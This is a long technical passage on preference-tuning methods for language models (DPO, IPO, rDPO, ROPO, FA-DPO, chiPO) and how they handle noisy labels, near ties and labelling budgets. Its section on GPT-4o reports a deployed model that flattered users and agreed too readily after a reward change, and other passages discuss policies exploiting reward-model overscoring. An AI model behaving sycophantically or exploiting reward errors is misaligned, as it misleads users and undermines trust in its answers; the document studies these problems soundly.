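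In the example of equally good responses with Gaussian error, C is exp(s²/(2β²)). With s = 0.1 and β = 0.05, C is 7.4 and the middle term is 0.74, but the policy's learned reward overstates its quality by only 0.2. The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, which a Gaussian satisfies only approximately. Halving β doubles the overstatement to 0.4 but raises C to almost 3,000, which makes the bound useless. The bound grows with the χ² divergence, which gives large probability ratios more weight than the KL divergence does. Some researchers therefore penalise the χ² divergence directly.

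Developers can't easily calculate the middle term for a real system, because L compares the learned scores with the true ones. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that preference labels don't normally reveal the true scores.

A lower clipping threshold c reduces sampling noise but distorts the penalty more. The bound is smallest when the share of log-ratios beyond the threshold equals 2a. With eight responses per prompt and δ = 0.05, that means clipping about 13% of the log-ratios for 1,000 prompts and about 4% for 10,000. Choosing c this way minimises the error in measuring the objective, which is a different goal from restraining the policy. Clipping also caps the penalty on any one response at βc, or 0.5 when β is 0.05 and c is 10. If the reward model overscores a rare response by more than that, the clipped penalty may no longer stop the policy from favouring it.

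### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

The best-known case of a reward change visibly affecting a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and that such ratings can favour more agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

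This looks more like a shared bias than random error. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and said only what it believed the cause was. It also didn't publish the difference in reward between agreeable and candid answers, so we can't use the case to estimate how weak a preference must be before training stops turning it into consistent behaviour.

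## Training on noisy pairs without a reward model

Developers who use DPO have no separate reward scores to inspect or rescale before labelling errors affect the policy. Several researchers have therefore tried to make the training loss robust to those errors.

### A near tie with one label

For each labelled pair, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(βh), where h = log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)).

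Let h be the change during training in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, so h starts at zero and the odds are multiplied by e^h. The training loss is the same as the one used to fit a reward model, with βh in place of the difference between the two responses' fitted rewards.

If many annotators judge a pair and a share q of them choose A, the loss is lowest when σ(βh) = q, so

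h = log(q / (1 − q)) / β.

For the two explanations of the blue sky, q is 52.5%. At β = 0.1 the best h is 1.0, which multiplies A's odds by 2.7, the same factor as under the closed-form policy.

With one label per pair, q is either 0 or 1. The loss is then 0.13 at βh = 2 and 0.007 at βh = 5, and it keeps falling however large h becomes. Raising β doesn't help, because β only sets how large h must be to reach a given loss. DPO therefore trains towards certainty on any pair with a single label, whether the pair is the near tie or A against the garbled explanation C.

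A reward model has the same problem, but developers stop its training early and then apply the KL penalty to the finite gap it has reached. DPO lacks this second step, which Azar, Rowland and colleagues identified as a weakness in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises their argument that the separate reward model was an important source of regularisation, and that without it DPO can converge to a policy that always gives the same response.

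Real DPO runs also stop early, usually after one to three passes over the data, and because all pairs train the same network weights, other pairs can counteract the effect of a bad label. Longer training weakens that protection. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B to summarise posts after reversing 20% of the labels. DPO's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries was 56.8% after one pass and 48.6% after three.

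### A bounded target

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability that the policy's response beats a rival response, minus the usual KL penalty. It doesn't convert preferences into Bradley–Terry rewards first. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss for one label as

loss = (βh − ½)².

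This loss has a finite minimum at h = 1/(2β). For a single label at β = 0.1, the target is 5, and doubling β halves it, so the penalty does restrain the policy. But a target of 5 multiplies the odds by 148, which is still a large change for a near tie.

With many labels, the best value of h is (q − ½)/β. For the near tie that is 0.25, a quarter of DPO's target at the same β. The two methods' coefficients therefore aren't comparable, even when the notation is the same. Notation also varies, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes 1/β where this convention has β.

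Flipping labels uniformly at rate ε multiplies q − ½ by exactly 1 − 2ε for every pair. With unlimited labels, IPO's formula shows that this has the same effect as a larger β, so lowering β can undo it, whereas no change of β can undo the flips under the logistic loss.

Because IPO's target is bounded, it removes bad answers less thoroughly than DPO. Annotators prefer A to C 88% of the time, which gives h = 3.8 at β = 0.1. A policy that started out equally likely to write A or C would still write C about 2% of the time. DPO's target for the same pair is 20, which practically eliminates C. A developer can lower β to remove C, but this also raises the target for every near tie that was labelled only once.

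Experimental results for IPO are mixed. The survey describes a synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. In Liang and colleagues' summarisation tests with 40% of labels reversed, IPO did much better than DPO on Llama-2-7B (51.6% against 35.2%) but worse on Mistral-7B (45.2% against 49.6%). Bounding the loss also doesn't distinguish biased labels from sound ones. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) compared DPO and IPO with reward-model distillation, which trains the policy to reproduce the score gaps of a separate reward model. The three methods performed similarly on unbiased preference data, but distillation did significantly better when the data were biased.

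### Softer labels

Label smoothing keeps the logistic loss but assumes that some labels are wrong. For an assumed flip rate ε, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh).

Researchers call this version conservative DPO, or cDPO. For a single label, the loss is lowest at βh = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is a finite target. If ε is 0.1, the target is log 9, or about 2.2.

Label smoothing can still push the two responses in a near tie much too far apart. A smoothed label of 90% is equivalent to assuming that 90% of people prefer the chosen response. At β = 0.1, h, the log of the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, would be about 22, so the odds would grow by a factor of 3.5 billion. A soft label of 52.5% would give h = 1. The smoothing would have to match how close each pair is, and a dataset with only one choice per pair doesn't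 record that.

Smoothing also doesn't undo existing label flips. For A and C, 88% of sincere choices favour A. If annotators reverse 20% of labels, A wins 73% of them. Smoothing with ε = 0.2 mixes in the opposite label again, so the policy learns only a 64% preference for A. The true gap is 2.0, but the fitted gap would be 0.99 without smoothing and 0.56 with it. Label smoothing therefore protects against overconfidence by weakening every preference, including the correct ones.

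### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a loss that does undo uniform flips on average. Write L₊ for the DPO loss with the label as recorded and L₋ for the loss with the label reversed. The robust DPO (rDPO) loss is

loss = [(1 − ε) L₊ − ε L₋] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why it works, suppose an annotator truly chose A, and write L(A) and L(B) for the ordinary losses with A and B as the chosen response. The dataset records A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. Averaged over the two cases, L(A) has the weight

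[(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = 1,

and L(B) has the weight

[−(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε)] / (1 − 2ε) = 0.

The average is therefore the loss that the true label would have given.

This correction makes individual labels noisier. Reversing a label changes the ordinary gradient with respect to βh by 1, and the corrected gradient by 1/(1 − 2ε). On a near tie, the standard deviation of the training signal grows by this factor and the number of labels needed grows by its square:

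| Flip rate | Standard deviation of the signal | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.25 | × 1.6 |
| 20% | × 1.67 | × 2.8 |
| 30% | × 2.5 | × 6.3 |
| 40% | × 5 | × 25 |
| 45% | × 10 | × 100 |

At a 20% flip rate, this is the same 2.8-fold increase as in the earlier sample-size calculation. The correction removes the bias but can't recover the information lost to flips. *Provably Robust DPO* likewise proves that flips multiply the bound on the policy's shortfall by a constant factor. In its experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, rDPO was more robust to noise than DPO and label smoothing.

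The corrected loss is unbiased on average over label flips, but this helps little when each pair has only one label. As h grows, L₊ approaches zero while L₋ grows roughly like βh, so the corrected loss falls towards minus infinity. The DPO loss's gradient with respect to βh shrinks towards zero as the policy comes to agree with a label, but the size of rDPO's gradient never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10%. If the network can memorise individual pairs, rDPO will make the policy near certain about a nearly tied pair faster than DPO does.

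The method also requires the flip rate. If the true rate is ε and the developer assumes ε′, the policy learns a preference p that satisfies

p − ½ = (q − ½)(1 − 2ε) / (1 − 2ε′),

where q is the share of sincere choices. Suppose annotators flip 10% of labels and the developer assumes 20%. The near tie moves only from 52.5% to 53.3%. But the 88% preference for A over C would become 101%, which no finite h can fit, so the policy would treat it as certain. In the opposite case, with a true rate of 20% and an assumed rate of 10%, the 88% preference becomes 79%. Overestimating the rate is therefore more dangerous for clear pairs than underestimating it. Liang and colleagues point out that rDPO cancels the effect of flips only if the assumed rate is exactly right. Label smoothing does so only at ε = 0.5, where it ignores the labels altogether.

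No single flip rate is right for every pair if annotators flip more labels on close pairs. Suppose they flip 40% of labels on the near tie and none on A against C, and the developer assumes the average of 20%. The correction would again turn the clear preference into a certainty, and it would shrink the preference in the near tie to 50.8%.

### Weighting each pair separately

Liang and colleagues' method, robust preference optimisation (ROPO), needs no estimate of the flip rate. Its theory assumes uniform flips, but its loss weakens the influence of labels that the policy finds implausible. It adds a second term to the DPO loss:

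loss ∝ −log σ(βh) + α · σ(−βh).

The main experiments use α = 14. The second term can't exceed α however strongly the policy disagrees with a label, which limits the damage one bad label can do. ROPO alternates between training and discarding the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each discarded pair, it samples new responses from the policy and adds a new pair with one of the original responses labelled as better.

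The extra term tolerates flips because its minimum doesn't depend on how close a preference is. If p = σ(βh) is the policy's implied probability that A is better, the term averaged over many labels is proportional to q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. This is linear in p, so its minimum is at p = 1 whenever q exceeds one half. Flips don't change which side of one half q is on, so they don't move the minimum. Liang and colleagues prove this and present it as an advantage. For near ties it is a serious drawback, because the term pushes p towards 1 even when q is only 52.5%.

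The DPO part of the loss softens this effect but doesn't remove it. With α = 14, the full loss turns a 52.5% preference into 68%. At β = 0.1, this multiplies A's odds by about 1,700, instead of the 2.7 that a 52.5% preference would give. Filtering can make this worse by removing the labels for B, which then have the higher losses but are the evidence that the pair is close. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that softer probabilities may help avoid discrimination against minorities, which is one reason they keep the DPO term.

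*When Human Preferences Flip*, from December 2025, takes the opposite approach and estimates a flip rate for every pair. Its method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), has the loss

loss = −log[(1 − ε_x) σ(βh) + ε_x σ(−βh)],

where ε_x is the estimated flip rate for that pair. The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label after a possible flip. Training fits this probability to the data, so σ(βh) itself can match the sincere preference. If the estimates of ε_x are correct, unlimited data lead to the same policy as clean labels would.

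The two corrections, rDPO and FA-DPO, behave very differently when the policy gives the recorded choice a low probability. Suppose that probability is 1% and the flip rate is 10%. DPO pushes the policy towards the recorded choice with a strength of 0.99, rDPO with 1.12 and FA-DPO with only 0.07. FA-DPO's push falls to zero when the flip rate ε_x is 0.5, and above that it trains the policy towards the opposite label.

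The next table gives the change in log-odds that minimises each loss on the blue-sky near tie at β = 0.1. The methods that need a flip rate assume 10%.

| Method | One label for A | Many labels, no flips | Many labels, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No limit | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| IPO | 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Label smoothing | 22 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| rDPO | No limit | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| FA-DPO | No limit | 1.25 | 1.00 |
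| ROPO | No limit | 7.4 | 6.1 |

With many labels and the right flip rate, rDPO and FA-DPO recover the correct value of 1. With one label, every method overshoots.

FA-DPO estimates ε_x with a logistic regression on three kinds of feature: the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are under the policy, and their scores under the policy's implied reward. It trains this estimator first, then alternates between updating the estimator and the policy. The proof that the estimator converges assumes that the policy already predicts sincere preferences correctly.

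That assumption hides a difficulty with near ties. If A wins 52.5% of the recorded labels, the true gap might be 0.1 with no flips, or 2 with a flip rate of 47%. Even unlimited labels on this pair couldn't distinguish the two cases, so the estimator has to rely on other pairs with similar features. If it wrongly attributes the near tie to flips, the policy will learn a gap 20 times too large.

### How the methods compare

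Liang and colleagues reversed labels at random in three datasets. The table shows win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for Mistral-7B trained with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels reversed. The model's outputs were compared with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for UltraFeedback, and with the dataset's preferred summaries for summarisation.

| Method | UltraFeedback | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
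| DPO | 90.6 / 86.2 / 82.7 | 63.0 / 56.8 / 49.6 |
| IPO | 88.5 / 87.3 / 82.9 | 62.0 / 57.0 / 45.2 |
| rDPO | 87.0 / 84.5 / 83.2 | 62.4 / 54.4 / 52.6 |
| Label smoothing | 76.3 / 63.6 / 58.9 | 59.4 / 56.6 / 49.4 |
| ROPO | 91.1 / 88.6 / 87.7 | 79.0 / 77.8 / 75.8 |

rDPO lost the least of the four older methods at 40% noise, but its advantage over plain DPO was at most three points. Label smoothing did badly on UltraFeedback even without added noise.

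ROPO led throughout, including by 16 points on summarisation before any labels were reversed. Liang and colleagues take this early lead as a sign that the original labels were already noisy. But ROPO also trains on new pairs that rank the dataset's responses above the policy's own, which could help when its summaries are compared with the dataset's, however noisy the labels are. On UltraFeedback with 40% noise, the new loss alone raised DPO's 82.7% to 86.3%. Adding filtering raised this to 88.1%, and adding the new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%.

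*When Human Preferences Flip* tested label flips that depended on the pair. It used a random logistic model of the features to calculate flip probabilities and reversed every label whose probability was high enough. The table shows win rates against the starting model when 40% of the labels were reversed. In the HH_Golden dataset, the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources and differ a lot in quality.

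| Model and dataset | DPO | rDPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 26.9 | 54.1 | 49.2 | 78.6 |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 64.4 | 57.8 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 56.1 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 35.4 | 36.7 | 36.4 | 59.0 |

ROPO's resistance to random flips mostly disappeared here. FA-DPO did best in all four settings. On HH_Golden, it still distinguished chosen from rejected responses with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for DPO.

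However, the test favoured FA-DPO. The flips followed a fixed rule based on features such as length, and FA-DPO's estimator looked for patterns in length, although the researchers withheld the other features from it to create some mismatch. A method that finds such a rule can correct most of the flipped labels, which would be impossible if annotators had made mistakes at random. Before adding noise, the researchers also removed UltraFeedback pairs whose ratings differed by 0.5 or less, about 31% of the training data, so the experiment largely excluded near ties.

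The win rates are also hard to interpret. On UltraFeedback, the win rate of Pythia-1B trained with DPO rose from 56.4% with 20% of labels reversed to 64.4% with 40%, although its accuracy had fallen almost to chance. The reversed labels may have rewarded a style that the judge rated highly, such as longer responses, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

### When noisy training still ranks correctly

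Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, ask when a policy trained on noisy labels will still rank new pairs correctly. Their theory covers DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, whose loss is flat once βh reaches 1. It allows for label noise from uniform flips and from uncertain annotators, whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with every reward gap divided by a constant.

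In their setting, each prompt has two possible one-token answers. The network represents prompts as points on a sphere, in two clusters, and the correct answer depends on the cluster. A parameter γ measures how tightly the points gather around each cluster's centre. With N examples and d dimensions, Im and Li prove that a policy will misrank at most a share

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

of new examples, for some constant c. The flip rate doesn't appear in this bound. It only has to stay below one half by a margin of order ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N), which shrinks as the dataset grows.

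This is encouraging for well-separated data. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the bound (ignoring c) is about 2% at γ = 0.1 but 37% at γ = 0.05. When clusters are more scattered, training also needs many more examples to tolerate the same flip rate.

The theorem requires the clusters to be far enough apart and training to be short enough that the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. Im and Li checked the geometry on Llama-3.1-8B with statements that express or reject a personality trait. The representations had almost equal lengths, and their average cosine similarity to the cluster centre was 0.96. Those statements are much simpler than two full explanations of the same fact.

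The guarantee also covers only the sign of h. A policy that multiplies A's odds by 2.7 and one that multiplies them by a billion both count as correct. The theorem can therefore explain why accuracy holds up when many labels are flipped, but it doesn't limit how far the policy shifts the odds between two nearly equal answers.

### When both responses become less likely

Similar responses can also lead DPO to lower the probability of both, even when the label is right. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so if the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 2 and that of the rejected response falls by 12, h is 10, just as if the chosen response had risen by 10 and the rejected one had not changed. Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues all reported in 2024 that both probabilities can fall during DPO training.

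This can happen when the two responses share tokens. Suppose the two explanations of the sky differ in one word and then continue with the same token, to which the policy gives a probability of 0.9 after A's wording and 0.6 after B's. DPO pushes the token's score in the output layer up in the first context and down in the second, with strengths of 0.1 and 0.4, because the gradient is larger where the token is less probable. If the network's representations of the two contexts have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, most of the downward push carries over to the first context. The net change there is proportional to 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.26, so the token's score falls after A's wording too.

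The token therefore becomes less likely after A's wording too. Its probability falls slightly more after B's, where the change is −0.31, so the loss still improves. The lost probability goes to other tokens, which may belong to responses that no annotator has seen. This simple calculation updates only the output layer, but it shows why similar wording makes the problem worse.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe a different route to the same result. Suppose the reference policy gives four responses the following probabilities, and the labels cover only the first two:

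| Response | True reward | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent, labelled | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Poor, labelled | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 2% |
| Excellent, unlabelled | 1 | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Bad, unlabelled | 0 | 5% | 94% | 26% |

One of the unlabelled responses is excellent and the other is bad, but the labels don't show which. The last two columns, calculated at β = 0.1, show what happens if DPO favours the bad one. It moves 94% of the probability to that response, and both labelled responses lose probability. The average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03.

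### A stronger penalty for rare responses

Huang and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is too weak when the labels cover the possible responses poorly. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL-regularised solution can multiply a response's probability by up to roughly e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million. The labels can't justify such a large increase for a response that the reference policy almost never produced.

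Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), adds a penalty on the χ² divergence, which grows with the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. In the DPO loss, this means replacing log z with

z + log z, where z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

and clipping the resulting gap. The largest possible increase is then of order 1 + R/β, or 21 in the same example. In the four-response case, χPO makes the same wrong guess but still gives most of the probability to the decent response. The average true reward rises to 0.36.

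The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π* and bounds the shortfall in true reward by a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of labelled pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, and V limits the implied reward gaps. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π*/π_ref over the responses of π*. It is 1 for the reference policy and 1,000 for a policy that always gives the same response, one the reference policy gives one time in a thousand. The corresponding result for DPO depends on the largest C of any policy in Π, even if the best policy is well covered.

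Huang and colleagues state several limits. The factor e^(2R) is about 55 for R = 2. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a network that can represent the ideal policy. The best β depends on C and on unknown true rewards, and they see no clear way to choose it from data. They also prove that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee for preferences that don't follow a single reward.

The χPO experiments used Pythia-1B on a summarisation task, with GPT-4o as the judge and three runs per setting. The table gives win rates and standard errors.

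| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods were indistinguishable. χPO did better when training was longer or the penalty weaker, although at β = 0.05 it also got worse after four passes. The experiment used one small model and one task, and added no label noise.

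The χ² penalty offers much less protection on a near tie between common responses. If the reference policy splits its probability equally between explanations A and B, neither probability can more than double, so the penalty on large ratios hardly applies. With a fitted gap of 0.1 and β = 0.05, the χPO solution gives A 74% of the probability, compared with 88% under the KL penalty alone. At β = 0.01, the χPO solution gives A 99.97%.

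## Remedies in labelling and reward modelling

A robust DPO loss is limited to the labels in the dataset. Developers can also ask annotators for more information during labelling, or treat the fitted reward scores with more caution.

### More labels or more pairs

The simplest remedy is to have several people label each pair, though correcting mistakes on clear pairs takes far fewer labels than settling close ones. If annotators flip 20% of their labels, a single label comparing explanation A with the garbled explanation C is right 73% of the time, and the majority of three is right 82% of the time. On the near tie between A and B, going from one label to three raises accuracy only from 52.5% to 53.7%, even with no flips.

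Developers should keep all three labels instead of only the majority verdict. When no labels are flipped, the majority favours A over C 96% of the time, so a reward model fitted to majority verdicts would learn a reward gap of 3.2 instead of 2. For the near tie, it would learn 0.15 instead of 0.1. These larger gaps have roughly the same effect on the policy as cutting β by a third.

With a fixed budget, each repeated label also costs the developer a new pair. Suppose the aim is to learn whether worked examples improve answers, and each pair compares a response that has one with a response that doesn't. Let b be the variance of the win rate between pairs and w the variance of single labels around their pair's win rate. With N labels in total and k on each pair, the variance of the estimated effect is

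(b + w/k) / (N/k) = (kb + w) / N.

This grows with k, so one label per pair is best if labels are the only expense. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 1, b is about 0.04 and w about 0.21. A second label is then better value than a new pair only if preparing a pair costs more than about 40% as much as labelling it once. Sampling two responses from a language model usually costs much less than that, but commissioning a prompt from a specialist may not.

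If each pair is labelled only once, the dataset can't show how often annotators agree, which pairs are close, or whether two groups of people want different things. I would label most pairs once, but collect repeat labels for a random subset and the whole test set.

Annotators can also give more information in each answer. If they can answer "about equal", and do so whenever they perceive a difference between −1 and 1 on the reward scale, detecting A's advantage over B by the earlier standard takes about 1,340 comparisons instead of 1,540. Even an infinitely fine scale of preference strength would require about 1,155 under the same logistic model. The saving is modest, and strength ratings are also noisy. In the three-day retest, people repeated only 59% of their slight preferences.

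### Skywork-Reward-V2

The best evidence on labelling budgets compares labelling carefully with labelling more pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and selected 26 million of them for training.

In the first stage, people checked a small share of the pairs under a strict protocol. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. The researchers trained a reward model, tested it on the human-checked pairs and retrieved unchecked pairs similar to the difficult ones. They retrieved eight for each pair the model got wrong. For a pair it got right, they retrieved four if its confidence was 52.5% and one if it was 88%. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The researchers ran this cycle eight times.

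The second stage used no human annotators. Software kept labels that agreed with the best reward model so far and sent the rest to the language models. A further filter used a "gold" reward model, trained only on the human-checked pairs. This filter kept a label if it agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model.

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely helped, but about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. After eight rounds of the first stage, the full method averaged 83.0 on the benchmarks, while a version without human guidance averaged 74.5.

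The benchmark average also rose more when annotators had more information and tools. It rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and to 74.2 under the full protocol with search and other tools. These tests used three different sets of pairs, which had given results up to 0.6 points apart beforehand, so the smallest gain may be due to chance.

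Liu and colleagues estimate that each human-checked pair costs $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At those prices, the 1,540 comparisons needed for our one near tie would cost $150 to $1,080.

To test the labelling methods, the researchers relabelled the human-checked pairs in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

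| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Part of the agreement in the last row reflects shared conventions, so it doesn't show that 93% of the objective labels are correct. The original labels came from the same protocol, and the examples came from the same human-checked set. If the protocol favours a certain style, a language model that learns the style will agree with the protocol's labels.

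Liu and colleagues also warn that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal", even with detailed guidelines. They found many pairs in which the user asked a vague question and both responses asked for clarification in different words. Annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide on and prioritised objective, uncontroversial ones. In early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn spurious cues such as text format, though the paper gives no figures for this.

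The resulting reward models improve policies. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four conversational benchmarks after training against the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 34.4 after training against an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. These benchmarks measure quality but not whether a policy still varies its choice among equally good answers.

### Estimating strength by a vote

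Most datasets record only which response was preferred. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tried to recover the strength of each preference. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, with the data in a different random order each time, and averaged the ten differences in reward between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair.

The average gap was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so the models scored the rejected response higher on average despite having trained on the label. For other pairs, the average gap was close to zero. In one pair with an average gap of 0.0027, the user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running interested the user, and the other asked what kind of programme.

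The vote matched GPT-4's judgements well. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the 500 validation pairs with the highest average gaps, 54.4% where the gap was near zero and 16.4% in the 500 with the lowest. When Wang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data, the models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate.

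They tried three treatments:

- Flipping reverses the labels with the lowest average gaps.
- Softening replaces a certain label with a probability, as in label smoothing.
- An adaptive margin requires the chosen response to win by more when the vote is stronger.

Flipping the lowest 20% of labels improved accuracy, so many of them were probably wrong. But some labels that contradict the vote may reflect honest preferences for the lower-scoring response, and reversing those inflates the gaps.

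Wang and colleagues then ran PPO without a KL penalty, which exposes the policy to the reward model's errors. Divergence from the reference policy rose sharply late in training with the ordinary reward model or one trained with margins alone, but rose steadily with the three reward models trained with suspect labels flipped or softened. GPT-4-turbo rated the resulting policies clearly more harmless, but the gain in helpfulness was smaller.

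### Whether margins push close responses apart

The adaptive margin changes the usual loss to

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

The paper prints the margin outside the logarithm, which is presumably a misprint, because there it would be a constant with no effect on training.

In this method m is the average gap from the vote, and it is negative when the vote contradicts the label. If a share q of many labels favours A, and m is the vote's gap in A's favour, the best fitted gap is

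m + log(q / (1 − q)).

The vote is added to the gap that the labels would have given. A perfect vote would double every gap, which the developer could undo by doubling β. But if the vote is wrong by 0.2, the full 0.2 error is added to the new gap, which is a large error for two explanations that are truly 0.1 apart.

Llama 2's developers instead took margins from annotators' ratings, using 3 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better" in one version. These margins always favour the chosen response. If labels on a near tie carry a margin m in whichever direction they point, the fitted gap grows by a factor of about (1 + e^m)/2:

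| Margin on both sides of the near tie | Fitted gap | A's share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.19 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.94 | Almost 100% |

A margin pushes close responses apart if annotators overstate how much they prefer one. If they correctly mark the near tie between A and B as negligible, that gap stays at 0.1, while a margin of 3 raises the gap between A and C from 2 to 4.9. A developer could then use a larger β to reduce the shift between A and B without making C likely again.

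### Comparing two preferences

People use rating scales differently, so one annotator's "slightly better" may be another's "better". Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask instead which of two preferences is stronger. The gap in the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(gap in stronger pair − gap in weaker pair).

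Training treats the weaker pair's gap as a constant, because training could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The DPO version uses β times the change in log-odds as the gap and limits the margin to between 0 and 10 for stability.

The comparisons were built in two ways from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Random sampling drew two pairs for each comparison and used the stronger one for training. With 120,000 comparisons, a pair stronger than 90% of the others would be used to train the policy about 3.6 times, and one stronger than 10% about 0.4 times. Balanced sampling, which the paper calls iterative, used every pair as the stronger one equally often. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B, with win rates as percentages. UltraRM, a larger reward model, judged the responses against those of plain DPO, and AlpacaEval 2.0 was a separate test that corrects for length.

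| Method | Accuracy on test labels | UltraRM win rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7 |
| Margins from the original scores | 71.9% | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Balanced sampling | 80.0% | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| Random sampling | 71.1% | 62.4 | 14.2 |

Balanced sampling improved accuracy by almost nine points, mainly by fitting weak preferences, but it did worse on strong ones. It had the higher accuracy of the two sampling methods but the lower win rate, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick the method that produces worse responses. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that balanced sampling overfits to noisy weak preferences.

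The advantage of random sampling over score-based margins is uncertain. It is only 1.1 points on UltraRM, and the reported error ranges overlap. UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback, the source of the strength labels, so it isn't an independent measure. In a smaller test with 5,000 pairs and strength labels from GPT-4.1-mini, random sampling had a larger lead, at 62.2% against 56.9%. No human compared preferences in either experiment, so it is unclear how reliably people can do it.

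A further doubt comes from one of the paper's robustness tests, which made strength labels less reliable by dividing the difference between two gaps by a temperature. At a temperature of 16, a label comparing two gaps that differ by 2 would be right only 53% of the time. Yet random sampling won 59% of comparisons at that temperature and 56% at a temperature of 1. If nearly random strength labels work as well as good ones, some of the benefit must come from something other than their accuracy. However, flipping labels uniformly did lower the win rate of both methods.

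More strength labels on the same pairs also stopped helping. With 7,500 pairs, the win rate under random sampling rose from 57% with one comparison per pair to 77% with four or eight, then fell to 72% with sixteen. More comparisons also meant more training, so the fall could reflect overfitting rather than a limit on the information in the labels.

### A loss for graded answers

*Beyond Binary Preferences* starts from how annotators might choose a grade. It assumes that they perceive the reward gap with some random error, and that thresholds divide the scale into bands such as "slightly better" and "much better". For a fitted gap s and a band from a to b, the probability of the grade is

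σ(b − s) − σ(a − s),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Training learns the thresholds along with the reward model, so developers don't need to choose margins by hand.

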